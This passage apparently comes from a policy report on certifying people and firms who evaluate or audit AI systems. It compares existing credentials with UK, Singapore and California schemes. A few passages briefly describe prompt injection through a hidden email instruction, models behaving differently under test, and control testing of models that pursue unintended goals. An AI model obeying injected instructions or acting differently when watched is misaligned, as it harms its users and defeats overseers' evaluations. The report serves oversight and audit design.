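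In an exam for evaluators, candidates might receive a model and have to find out what it can do. In the exam for managers, they would receive the finished report and a launch date, and would have to decide what to do while a sales director presses them to launch. They might have to notice that the evaluators tested an earlier version of the model, then choose between delaying the release and limiting it to fewer users. Several answers could be defensible, so examiners would mark candidates on their reasons and on whether they consulted the right people.

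Examiners could also simulate an incident, giving the candidate new facts every half hour and asking them to decide what to tell the regulator and when. Such exercises test judgement better than multiple choice. Examiners might use references from former colleagues as evidence that a manager would refuse to sign off early, but candidates choose their own referees.

Rules for managers vary more by country and industry than the principles of measurement do. A manager at an insurer needs different legal knowledge from one at a frontier AI developer. The certification body could test the common parts of the job in a core examination and cover the law in short modules that it can replace quickly.

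### Training, appeals and discipline

Certification bodies often want to sell courses as well as examinations. ISO/IEC's draft treats this as a threat to impartiality but does not ban it. Under the draft, a certification body that also trains people could not make its own course compulsory if equivalent training existed elsewhere, or suggest that taking its course would make certification easier. Examiners could not normally assess people they had trained unless the body showed how it controlled the conflict. In AI evaluation, many of the people qualified to examine will also be teaching, so the body should be careful about which candidates each examiner assesses.

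The draft also required balanced participation by the groups with an interest in the scheme, and barred certification bodies from requiring applicants to belong to an association. For an AI credential, these groups would include evaluators, developers, companies that use AI, and people AI systems may harm. Developers could advise on what the work involves, but they should not control the examination their own evaluators must pass.

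Candidates who fail need a way to appeal. Someone who took no part in the original decision should check whether the examiners followed the procedure and applied the marking guide. This is easy with a multiple-choice paper. For a practical test, the certification body should keep the candidate's code, notes and model outputs so that a second examiner can mark the same work.

The examination can test whether a candidate knows the rules of conduct, but a code of ethics covers how holders behave after they are certified. An evaluator's code might require holders to disclose who pays them, report failed attempts as well as successful ones, and refuse to sign a report that a client has altered. ISO gives a breach of the code as an example of a reason to suspend or withdraw a certification. A voluntary body cannot stop a former holder from working, but it can publish the withdrawal so clients can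 find out.

Discipline works only if someone can discover and prove the misconduct. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they risked losing their certification. Evaluators' contracts would need to let the certification body see confidential reports when it investigates a complaint. Without that access, the body would mostly punish misconduct that was already public. It would also have to protect the client's secrets and the evaluator's right to reply.

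### Renewal

A certificate should expire before much of its holder's knowledge goes out of date. ISO advises certification bodies to base the time between reviews of a scheme on how fast the work and its technology change. If a quarter of the examined material that is still current went out of date each year, about 56% would be current after two years and only 42% after three. Nobody has measured the real rate for AI evaluation, but the pilot results of successive examinations would give some indication.

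Hours of continuing education are a common condition for renewal, but a weak one on their own. IAS criticises certification bodies that rely mainly on such hours without checking that holders are still competent. A two-year certificate could require a short practical update and a sample of recent work. Repeating the whole examination every two years would be expensive, and the dispute over medical recertification shows how strongly professionals may resist it. Basic statistics and the rules on conflicts of interest change slowly, so renewal could focus on new methods and kinds of AI system.

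### Whether the science is settled enough

Some evaluators doubt that anyone yet knows how to do the work well. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She thinks evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient. If they are right, an examination could reward methods that later prove mistaken. It could also hold back better methods, because candidates would study what the examiners expected.

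*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) had already found no consensus on how to perform AI audits. Two years later, AISI still considered it an open question how to test a whole system rather than a model, how much to disclose and what to prioritise when resources are limited. The International Network's guidance leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. These are some of the most important tests of frontier models, so an examination based on the guidance would be weakest where mistakes could do most harm.

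Evaluators still see some value in their results. Stosz considers them some of the best evidence the industry has on the safety of its models. Lam and colleagues, all affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, argued that auditors should have standard training and accreditation and follow a code of ethics, even though auditing methods were unsettled.

One reply to the objection is to certify process and conduct first. Evaluators disagree about how to measure deception, but hardly anyone defends using the same tasks to choose a prompt and to report its score, deleting failed runs or hiding a payment from the developer. A certificate could state that its holder can run an automated evaluation and report it honestly, without implying that the holder can tell whether a model is safe. Clients might still think it implies this, as the ACM feared the public would with licences for software engineers.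 A person can also follow every step correctly and still miss a dangerous ability. Even so, the certificate would exclude some bad work, and its claims would be true.

Short validity periods limit how long an outdated method can keep its official approval, but they don't make the first examination more accurate. They also require a steady supply of new questions, which a small certification body may struggle to write and pilot.

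Holders of a general credential could also earn specialist endorsements in areas such as biology, cybersecurity or AI agents. ISO's guide gives the similar example of crane operators, who can certify separately for tower cranes and mobile cranes. Each specialty could open its examination once its methods were ready. However, 300 holders spread evenly over six specialties would leave only 50 in each, too few for reliable statistics on the exam questions. A new body should probably start with a general examination and one or two specialties.

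The pilot could settle part of this dispute for each skill. The certification body could ask respected evaluators to complete the same practical tasks, then have independent examiners mark the results without seeing the names. If the examiners agreed on which work was good, the skill would be a reasonable candidate for the examination. Their agreement would not prove them right, because a whole field can share a mistake. If they kept disagreeing about work on deception but agreed about statistics, the body could certify statistics and leave deception out for now.

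### AI assistance in the examination and the job

AI can help a certification body write questions, mark answers and watch candidates for cheating. The standard now allows AI to invigilate, and ISO (2026) expects certification bodies to check what AI tools produce and keep people in charge of them. Under the 2025 draft, a body would also have to show that its use of AI was valid, reliable and fair, and tell candidates when they were dealing with an AI system. Melconian points out that the certification body is still responsible for the result if a company supplies the tool.

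These rules cover the certification body's use of AI, but candidates' use of it is a separate problem. A current model can probably answer most multiple-choice questions about AI evaluation, so an unsupervised online test would reveal little about the person taking it. The written paper therefore needs strict supervision, preferably at a test centre. Candidates' reports from before the examination are weaker evidence than they used to be, because an AI system may have written them. Interviewers can check whether candidates understand their reports.

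A ban on AI tools makes less sense in the practical test. Evaluators already use language models to improve prompts, grade answers and search thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating. The International Network recommends checking such automated judgements against human ones on a representative sample. To test whether candidates do this, the examination could supply an AI grader that is right 90% of the time but whose errors nearly always favour the model. Candidates should find this bias if they read a sample of the transcripts, but will report too high a score if they rely on the grader's overall accuracy.

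Before each sitting, the certification body should give the practical test to an AI system working alone. If the pass mark is 65 and the AI scores 70, a candidate could pass by copying its work, and the examiners would need harder or different tasks. They might also find that AI can now do part of the job, and the blueprint should then give that part fewer marks. The examiners would need to repeat the check whenever a much stronger model is released. All candidates should use the same tools during the test, so that nobody gains an advantage by paying for a better model.

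## What existing AI credentials test

Several organisations already sell individuals a credential in AI governance, audit or security. Most depend on a multiple-choice examination about how companies should manage the AI they use. A few are for people who test AI systems, but their issuers seem to have designed them for ordinary software testing or cybersecurity rather than for evaluating frontier models.

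### Credentials for managers

The IAPP, the privacy association behind the CIPP, also awards the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists risk managers, data scientists, AI project managers and social scientists among the credential's intended candidates. Candidates need no particular experience. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, and about 30% of those in the 2024 version concerned case studies. IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. Passing is therefore better evidence of basic knowledge than of long experience.

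IAPP has already reorganised the exam once. The handbook took effect in April 2024 with seven subject areas, and IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* announced a version with four, effective from February 2025. The four areas cover the foundations of AI governance, applicable laws and standards, the development of AI systems, and their deployment and use. The change partly merged overlapping material, so it doesn't show how fast the knowledge goes out of date.

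ISACA, an international association for people who audit, secure and manage IT, has three AI credentials and is preparing a fourth. Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), launched in April 2026, comes closest to the job of an AI safety manager. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* lists tasks such as adding AI risks to a risk register, setting acceptable levels of risk, planning for incidents and checking human oversight at critical decision points. The outline also covers accountability, but not pressure from colleagues to approve a launch early.

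Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for people who run security teams. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*, their tasks include designing a secure architecture for AI systems, checking suppliers' products and containing security incidents. ISACA's fourth credential will cover AI governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (2026) reported that ISACA was accepting applications for a trial version in October 2026 and planned to launch the credential early in 2027. The credential will probably compete with the AIGP for many candidates.

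Two other credentials have a broad audience. IEEE, the engineers' association, certifies individuals through its CertifAIEd programme, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, developed the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate with Northeastern University. TAISE combines a course with an exam on its content, so it is closer to an assessment-based certificate than to a certification. Both programmes can teach people which questions to ask about an AI system, but neither is a practical test of whether they can measure a model's capabilities.

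#### Who may apply

ISACA's entry rules are stricter than IAPP's, but they exclude some of the people who know most about AI. Candidates for AAIR must hold one of 27 designations ISACA lists, 13 of which are accountancy qualifications. ISACA says AAIR does not cover the basics of IT risk, so candidates must already know them. AAISM requires either the CISSP or ISACA's own security management certification, the CISM.

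As a result, a chartered accountant who has never tested a model can apply for AAIR, while a researcher who has evaluated frontier models for five years has to earn an older credential first. This is close to what Abbott's theory of competing professions predicts, since members of established occupations can apply for the new qualification before others can.

The table compares the AIGP with ISACA's three current credentials, including AAIA, its credential for auditors. Some details come from companies that sell courses and practice questions. Training Camp's *The Advanced in AI Security Management Certification Explained* (2026) gives the length of the AAISM exam, Open Exam Prep gives the length of the AAIR exam, and Trainocate's *ISACA Certified Advanced in AI AAIR* gives the AAIR renewal rule.

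| | AIGP | AAIR | AAISM | AAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended holder | People from many professions who govern AI | IT risk managers | Security managers | IT auditors |
| Entry requirement | None | One of 27 listed designations | CISM or CISSP | An audit certification or another qualifying credential |
| Questions and time | 100 in 3 hours, including an optional 15-minute break | 90 in 2.5 hours | 90 in 2.5 hours | 90 in 2.5 hours |
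| Content | Foundations; laws and standards; development; deployment and use | Governance 37%, life cycle 21%, risk programme 42% | Governance 31%, risk 31%, technologies and controls 38% | Governance and risk 33%, operations 46%, audit tools and techniques 21% |
| Practical test | None | None | None | None |
| Renewal | Every two years, with continuing education | 10 hours of AI-related education a year | Every three years, with continuing education | Continuing education |

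It is hard to say how many people hold any of these credentials. Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, told reporters in October 2026 that uptake of its AI training had been positive, especially in Europe, the US and Asia, but Infosecurity Magazine gives no figures.

### Credentials for auditors

ISACA designed Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) for people who already audit IT systems. Under the 2025 candidate guide, it was open to holders of any of three audit and accounting qualifications, and ISACA widened the list that July. Of the guide's 23 tasks, 21 begin with "evaluate", but the word means something different in AI safety. An AAIA holder evaluates a company's incident management, for example, by checking whether it has clear procedures and follows them, whereas an AI safety evaluator would test the model itself.

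Testing is one of seven topics in the outline's largest domain, AI operations. If the topics in that domain had equal weight, about six of the 90 questions would be about techniques for testing AI systems. The smallest domain covers audit planning, sampling, evidence and reports, all of which are useful to someone who examines a developer's safety practices.

A candidate can pass ISACA's exam without knowing much about testing. ISACA reports results for each domain, but only the total number of correct answers counts, so a good score on governance can make up for a poor one on audit techniques. The pass mark is a scaled score of 450, on a scale from 200 to 800. Candidates may not bring a calculator, so it is difficult to test serious statistics.

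ISACA also allows four attempts in twelve months, with a wait of at least 30 days before the first retake and 90 days before each later one. If an incompetent candidate has a 30% chance of passing each attempt, as in the worked example of uptake, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in four attempts is 76%. Four attempts cost a non-member $2,396, which will deter some weak candidates, but not those whose employers pay.

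#### ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors

A lead auditor heads the team that checks a company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Several private organisations offer lead auditor certificates, usually after a short course. Certiprof, for instance, sells one in a series that also includes a certificate in prompt engineering, the writing of instructions for AI models.

The certificate does not entitle its holder to certify companies. Only a certification body for management systems can do that, and it chooses its own auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these bodies beyond those in the general standard for certifiers of management systems, but it does not create a credential for individuals.

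Suppose a company that sells software to hospitals applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body has to work out what the company does with AI, what the audit team needs to know, and how much time the audit will take. It must then check that the team is competent in auditing, AI technology, the risks of AI and the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. A lead auditor certificate can be part of the evidence, but the certification body is still responsible for checking the team's competence.

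These rules should keep out auditors who know nothing about AI, but they don't make auditors model testers. If the hospital supplier promises to test its chatbot for dangerous medical advice before every update, the auditor can select a few updates and ask for the test records. Those records may show that the company ran every test it promised and the chatbot passed. The auditor would not normally repeat the tests, so a company with well-kept records and weak tests could still get its certificate.

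### Credentials for people who test AI systems

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which coordinates exams for software testers around the world, has offered a certificate in AI testing since 2021. It covers more about how to test a model than any other established credential. Candidates must already hold the ISTQB's foundation certificate. The original exam had 40 multiple-choice questions and lasted an hour.

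One technique in the 2021 syllabus, metamorphic testing, is useful when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, a model that estimates loan risk should not rate an applicant as riskier when only their income has changed and it has risen. If it does, the tester has found a fault without knowing the applicant's true risk. The syllabus also covers adversarial attacks, bias and the quality of training data.

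However, ISTQB published that syllabus more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and much of it concerns models that sort items into categories or predict numbers. A frontier model writes open-ended answers and can carry out long tasks, so evaluators have to decide what counts as success and how hard to try to get the model to succeed. The multiple-choice format also limits what the exam can test, as it does for the ISACA exams.

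Cybersecurity organisations have moved into the field more recently. EC-Council (2026), known for its Certified Ethical Hacker credential, launched four AI certifications in February 2026. One of them, the Certified Offensive AI Security Professional, is for people who look for vulnerabilities in language models and simulate attacks on them. CompTIA launched its SecAI+ exam the same month, according to *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026). The guide also covers three AI credentials from GIAC, another security certifier.

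Security testing overlaps with frontier evaluation but addresses different risks. A security tester might hide an instruction in an email to see whether an AI assistant that reads the email obeys it. This attack, called prompt injection, would most likely harm the assistant's owner. A frontier evaluator may instead test whether a model can help its user make a biological weapon. Such a model could be dangerous even while doing exactly what its user wants. People who are good at prompt injection have some of the skills for this second test, particularly persistence in rewriting prompts, but they also need a way to measure the model's knowledge and a biologist to judge its answers.

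#### The ISC2 plan

ISC2, which awards the CISSP, announced in July 2026 that it would develop an AI security certification. Its other exams already included AI questions, but Casey Marks, its chief operating officer, told Network World that practitioners had identified responsibilities that those exams did not cover (*ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*, 2026). At that stage, ISC2 had not decided which subjects the certification would cover or which professionals it was for.

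By late October, ISC2 had chosen six domains for its AI security certification, which still had no name. They cover AI concepts, governance, data and model security, secure architecture, operations and incidents, and, in the last domain, threats, testing and the life cycle. Infosecurity Magazine's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026) reports that 10,000 volunteers contributed through job task analysis surveys. ISC2 wants 3,000 more to take a pilot exam in December 2026 and, if the pilot succeeds, expects to launch the certification in the first quarter of 2027.

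The size of ISC2's pilot shows the advantage of an established certifier. If 60% of 3,000 people answer a question correctly, the true figure is probably between 58% and 62%, a far narrower range than a pilot with 40 people would give. A certification body for frontier evaluators could not find 3,000 suitable volunteers. But ISC2's volunteers are mostly security professionals, so its pilot can show only whether the exam measures AI security reliably.

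Candidates will need at least four years of paid work in cybersecurity or AI-related fields, including two in cybersecurity. The CISSP and several other ISC2 credentials will automatically satisfy this requirement. An evaluator from machine learning or biology who has never worked in cybersecurity would not qualify.

### How much of a frontier evaluation the exams cover

The table compares the ISACA outlines, the most detailed for any of the credentials above, with the eight skills in the illustrative blueprint for AI evaluators.

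| Skill | Closest match in ISACA's outlines | What the exams leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Threats and risk scenarios, in AAISM and AAIR | Working out how an unfamiliar model could harm people outside the company |
| Test design | Testing techniques and audit planning, in AAIA | Designing a test of a model's abilities |
| Capability elicitation | None | The whole skill |
| Statistics | Sampling and data analysis, in AAIA | Analysing results from repeated attempts by a model |
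| Secure handling of models | Security architecture and controls, in AAISM | Setting up an isolated test environment |
| Judging whether a model behaves differently under test | None | The whole skill |
| Reporting limits | Audit reports, in AAIA | Writing a report on uncertain results |
| Conflicts of interest | A code of ethics that all holders must follow | Handling dependence on a developer's goodwill |

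Capability elicitation and judging behaviour under test account for 30% of the marks in the illustrative blueprint, but neither appears in the ISACA outlines. The outlines cover the other skills mainly as knowledge. An AAIA candidate has an average of 100 seconds per question, which is too short for the repeated attempts that elicitation requires.

The IAPP's domains also cover governing AI rather than testing it. The ISTQB certificate is closer to test design. The EC-Council credential is closer to elicitation, since attackers and evaluators both try to make a model do what it has so far refused or failed to do. However, EC-Council's description of the skills is not evidence of how well its exam measures them. None of these credentials is good evidence that its holder can run a dangerous-capability test on a frontier model.

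These credentials are more useful for other parts of AI assurance. AAIA covers much of what an evaluator needs to know to examine a developer's governance. A bank hiring someone to keep its AI risk register would learn something from an applicant's AAIR certificate, but less about whether the applicant can interpret an evaluator's report. Model training, testing and validation form one of four topics in a domain worth 21% of the exam, which is about five questions if the topics are weighted equally.

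### UKAS, ANAB and the meaning of "accredited"

In September 2025, the UK government reported that none of the AI assurance certifications on the market came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. TRECCERT, a private body that certifies individuals, has since claimed accreditation from the American accreditor ANAB. Both statements can be true, because the government's finding covered only UKAS accreditation at that date. UKAS and ANAB belong to an international arrangement under which accreditors recognise each other's work, so a British client could reasonably give weight to an ANAB accreditation.

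Accreditation applies to particular certifications rather than to everything a body sells, so the client would still need to check which ones it covers. In its AAIA guide, for example, ISACA describes four of its older certifications as accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, but AAIA is not among them. The American accreditation of those four would not have contradicted the UK government's statement, but a buyer who saw ISACA described as "accredited" could easily assume that AAIA was too.

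If TRECCERT's accreditation covers an AI certificate, it addresses part of the government's concern about quality. But even an accredited lead auditor certificate would still be a qualification in auditing management systems.

### Issuers' claims about demand

Issuers generally say that employers want these credentials. ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* refers to growing demand for AI auditing expertise. EC-Council's announcement cites estimates that AI will affect 40% of jobs and that 87% of organisations report AI-driven attacks. Certiprof says that "top-tier enterprise employers actually value" the frameworks its holders learn. Its release offers a pathway for the 2026 job market, but the tools it covers include Claude 3.5, a model from 2024.

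Most of these figures concern the spread of AI or its risks. ISACA found that only 32% of the professionals it surveyed thought their organisations dealt adequately with AI risks such as privacy, bias and security. Employers could respond by asking for a certificate, but they could also train existing staff, hire a consultancy or do nothing. Better evidence of demand would be the share of job advertisements that require a particular credential, or the number of employers that reject otherwise good applicants who lack it.

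ISC2 (2026) quoted Marks in July as saying that the cybersecurity community was "clear" about its need for credible ways to demonstrate readiness for AI. Three months later, ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, was more cautious, telling Infosecurity Magazine (*ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, 2026) that hiring needs where AI and cybersecurity meet were still uncertain, and that a bank and a hospital describe the jobs very differently. ISC2 is gathering employers to help them write job descriptions for these roles. The first results are due in spring 2027, after the planned launch of the exam.

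## Schemes for certifying AI evaluators and auditors

Britain, Singapore, California and a group of researchers have each designed a way to identify people or organisations that are fit to evaluate or audit AI systems. Britain plans to start with individuals and Singapore with testing firms, while the researchers would certify both. California will require auditors to register but will not test them, and will offer an optional designation to organisations that can show expertise. All these schemes are so new that the evidence consists of laws, plans and announcements, which show what the designers intend but are poor evidence of how well the schemes will work.

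### Britain's plan to start with individuals

The UK government set aside certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms mainly because it thought the market was too young for either. Its reasons in favour of certifying individuals were largely commercial. It expected that firms could cite their certified staff when competing for work, and that people who wanted to enter the field would know which training would help them do so. Assurance firms, especially small ones, had reported trouble finding and keeping suitable staff. These are stronger reasons to think that a credential would help the industry grow than to think that certified people would do better audits.

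The government kept the other two options open. Certified processes might give customers more consistent service and make it easier for British firms to sell abroad. Officials thought the most practical early step for firms was an accredited certificate for their management systems.

Within assurance, the government suggested certifying auditors first, since auditing is relatively mature and other people rely on its results. People who test frontier models might count as auditors under such a scheme, because the research behind the plan treated technical assessment as one kind of audit work. The research also found that auditors must be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, so the examination would have to be very broad.

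In June 2026, the government convened a consortium to prepare the ground, with BCS in the lead. It has five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year, as BCS sets out:

| Workstream | Task | Due in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | Define what practitioners need to know and do, and how people can move in from fields such as cybersecurity and internal audit | A skills framework |
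| Code of ethics and registration | Write a voluntary code and find a way for practitioners to show that they follow it | The code and a registration process |
| Information access | Work out what information each kind of assurance needs from the client | A list of requirements |
| Data standards and international fit | Compare the British approach with those of the EU and the US | Recommendations |
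| Building the profession | Consider certification, registration and the route to formal recognition | Recommendations and a vision paper |

The first year ends around June 2027. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the code, the skills framework and the information requirements as building blocks for a later certification scheme, again with auditing as the likely starting point. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, runs the consortium's industry advisory group.

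A register may therefore be set up before any test of competence. BCS describes a professional register as a likely way for practitioners to show that they follow the code, so the first people on it might only have to promise good conduct. The consortium has not yet decided what would happen to someone who broke that promise. A client who saw "registered AI assurance professional" on a website could easily assume that someone had tested the person's skills.

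BCS has an interest in the outcome. It has already recommended its own register to the government, and it now leads the group that will advise on whether AI assurance needs certification, registration or both. The other founding members will probably limit its influence. They are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the effects of AI on society) and two independent experts. None of these organisations mainly tests frontier models. Unless the consortium asks frontier evaluators to help write the skills framework, the framework may resemble the qualifications of older professions, as Abbott's theory of competing professions would predict.

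### Singapore's accreditation of testing firms

Singapore started with accreditation for firms because companies that wanted outside testers had no clear definition of a qualified tester, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board (2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of a government agency, will run it.

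AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is for companies that test generative AI applications as a service, and it doesn't require their employees to hold a credential. A firm that only sells testing software can't apply. Only one of the five criteria concerns technical skill. For that one, the foundation will check the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as a government starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The other four cover the firm's track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances, its capacity, and whether it can do the work it advertises.

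Accreditation lasts 12 months, compared with two years for the IAPP's AI governance credential, so the foundation can raise its standards at each annual renewal. The foundation charges applicants nothing, so it lacks the financial motive for leniency that Lizzeri found in certifiers. But it may still be tempted to be lenient, because the programme exists partly to build up a supply of testing firms.

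The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. This addresses the early problem in the worked example of uptake, where hardly anyone wants a credential few buyers know. A small testing firm might apply just for the introductions, even if the mark meant nothing to its clients yet.

The foundation says that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe, and that a test result applies only to an agreed set of risks at the time of the test. The customer remains responsible for any remaining risk. The published rules include no penalty for bad work during the 12 months, though a firm would have to qualify again when they end.

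The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. In its description of the scheme, it was still inviting early expressions of interest and listed no accredited firms, so there is no basis yet for judging how strict the assessment is or how many firms will pass.

### Tiers and endorsements for frontier auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program designed around the most capable models, unlike either government's scheme. It would begin with a foundational tier for individuals, covering knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add specialty endorsements in capability evaluation, information security, cybersecurity, biosecurity, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) or control (whether safeguards would hold if the model pursued other goals).

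Organisations could earn accreditation too, based on how many of their staff hold credentials and how they manage the quality of their work. Governments might require it for some purposes, such as public contracts. People without a credential could still take part in audits in limited roles. For example, in an audit of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the lead auditor might hold the foundational credential and the biosecurity endorsement, and a virologist with neither might analyse the model's answers. The virologist would gain audit experience, and the client would know who was responsible for the conclusions.

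This arrangement suits work that needs several kinds of specialist. It would also let the field draw on universities. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students and academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. The proposal gives little detail on how to test these skills, which is the hardest part. The objection that evaluators don't yet agree on what good work is would apply most strongly to an endorsement in alignment or control.

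The same paper describes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits rather than auditors. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. Even an excellent auditor with strong credentials could therefore provide only a low level of assurance if given little access.

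#### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want accredited auditors to be overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. Governments would have the final say on its standards, but it could pay higher salaries than a government agency can. It would inspect auditors, revoke credentials, impose fines and refer serious cases for enforcement.

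One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Backchecks in the Gujarat pollution experiment worked similarly and exposed false reports that certification had failed to prevent. To reduce the risk of capture, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

A voluntary body could run the credential, but fines and compulsory inspections would need legislation. Brundage and colleagues accept that legislation may take time. Until then, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Any credential for evaluators is hard to validate without records of their performance, and these studies would supply some.

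Legal protection might give auditors a reason to join a certification scheme. A developer could sue an auditor whose honest report drove down its share price, and auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a rule that shields auditors from some lawsuits if they follow established best practice. If an oversight body defined that practice, an accredited auditor could presumably show compliance more easily than an unaccredited one, which would make the credential valuable even to evaluators with excellent reputations.

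The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom necessarily agree with every claim. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test frontier models. Their involvement makes it more likely that the tiers match real work, but the credential would also probably favour their employers.

### California's register of auditors

California has the most detailed rules, set out in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires some auditors to register, and SB 813 offers organisations a voluntary designation.

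CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives text that defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system or model on behalf of someone else. Auditors must register only if they conduct "covered AI audits", which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A consultant who checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it had to publish would probably have to register. A biologist whom the developer hires to find out what information about viruses an unreleased model can provide might not, because the test may have nothing to do with legal compliance. Much of AI evaluators' work therefore seems to fall outside the registration requirement.

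The act gave California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register, and the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought this forward to 1 December 2027. A law-firm summary published by Mondaq gives both that date and 1 May 2027 for the opening, but under the order the May deadline is for the criteria that SB 813 requires. The ban on unregistered people offering, selling or conducting covered audits still starts on 1 January 2029, so auditors will have 13 months to register before it takes effect.

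To register, an auditor gives the agency its business name and contact details, the state laws it audits against, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also supply a standard procedure that names the technical standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information and issues a registration number.

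The stricter rules apply once the auditor starts work. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or take on a client if another interest would compromise their independence. They may not assign anyone who held a responsible job at the client in the area under audit during the previous 12 months. Each report must describe gaps in the evidence or access, and auditors must keep their records for ten years. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the client only while they are working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from taking one for a year afterward.

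Anyone can report misconduct to the agency through its website, and auditors must not punish employees who do so. After giving an auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem, the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. From 2029, removal would end the auditor's right to do covered audits, which is a harsher sanction than a voluntary certification body can impose.

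#### Registration without an examination

A compulsory register resembles a licence because it makes unregistered work illegal, but licence applicants normally have to show that they are competent. California's registrants only have to supply information and pay a fee, so incompetent auditors can register too.

From 2029, every auditor who does this work will have a registration number, so clients will learn very little from it. The law requires the agency to display a prominent statement that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. A register is better suited to helping the state find auditors and remove those who misbehave.

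Since the state does not test competence, the list of certifications may be the most informative part of an entry. Clients could use it to compare auditors, and auditors without a certification might look bad beside those with several. This would help a strong voluntary credential spread. But the act does not require the agency to check the quality of the certifications it publishes, so a certificate from a two-day course could appear next to one that took years to earn.

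Credentials could also serve as evidence under the law. A registered auditor must ensure that the people on each audit "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge, skills and abilities. If the agency investigated a poor audit, the firm would need to show that its team had met this requirement, and recognised certificates would be an obvious way to do so. The agency can also adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. It could probably use that power to name an existing credential as one acceptable proof, much as the US Defense Department did with the CISSP, though the act does not require it to.

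Licensed accountants have already secured special treatment. They still have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. The Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, investigates complaints about them. The exemption also covers the duty to assemble a competent team and any extra standards the agency adopts, so a new requirement for an AI credential might not apply to accountants. Their own code requires professional competence, but it was not written for testing language models. Abbott's theory suggests that established professions will try to win such exemptions early.

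#### SB 813 and voluntary designation

SB 813 creates a designation for independent verification organisations. Unlike applicants to the register, these organisations must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, they must also use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods, governance and funding sources, and the agency can suspend or end a designation. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027.

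No company has to hire a designated organisation, but the risk of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to care who does their audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, SB 813 makes an audit under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's summary suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour, but notes that the phrase is unclear. An audit could presumably hurt the company if it found a fault that the company then ignored.

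California's agency will have to write its criteria at about the time Britain's skills framework is due, or slightly before, and existing AI credentials don't test whether someone can evaluate a frontier model. The agency may therefore rely at first on an organisation's past work and written methods, and perhaps accept staff credentials when better ones exist. The law also requires it to accept suitable audits that companies have already had under other frameworks, which saves money but could include audits that were never meant to test frontier models.

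BSA, a trade group for software companies, called a state-specific framework premature. Its members would face more complications if every state wrote its own criteria, so it has a commercial reason to object. The objection still has some merit, because fifty definitions of a qualified auditor would divide an already small field. BSA did welcome amendments of 24 August 2026 that removed a planned state commission on AI standards and made clear that audits were optional.

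### Audit duties and proposals for a state licence

California regulates who may perform compliance audits but does not require anyone to have one, whereas Illinois's SB 315 requires audits.

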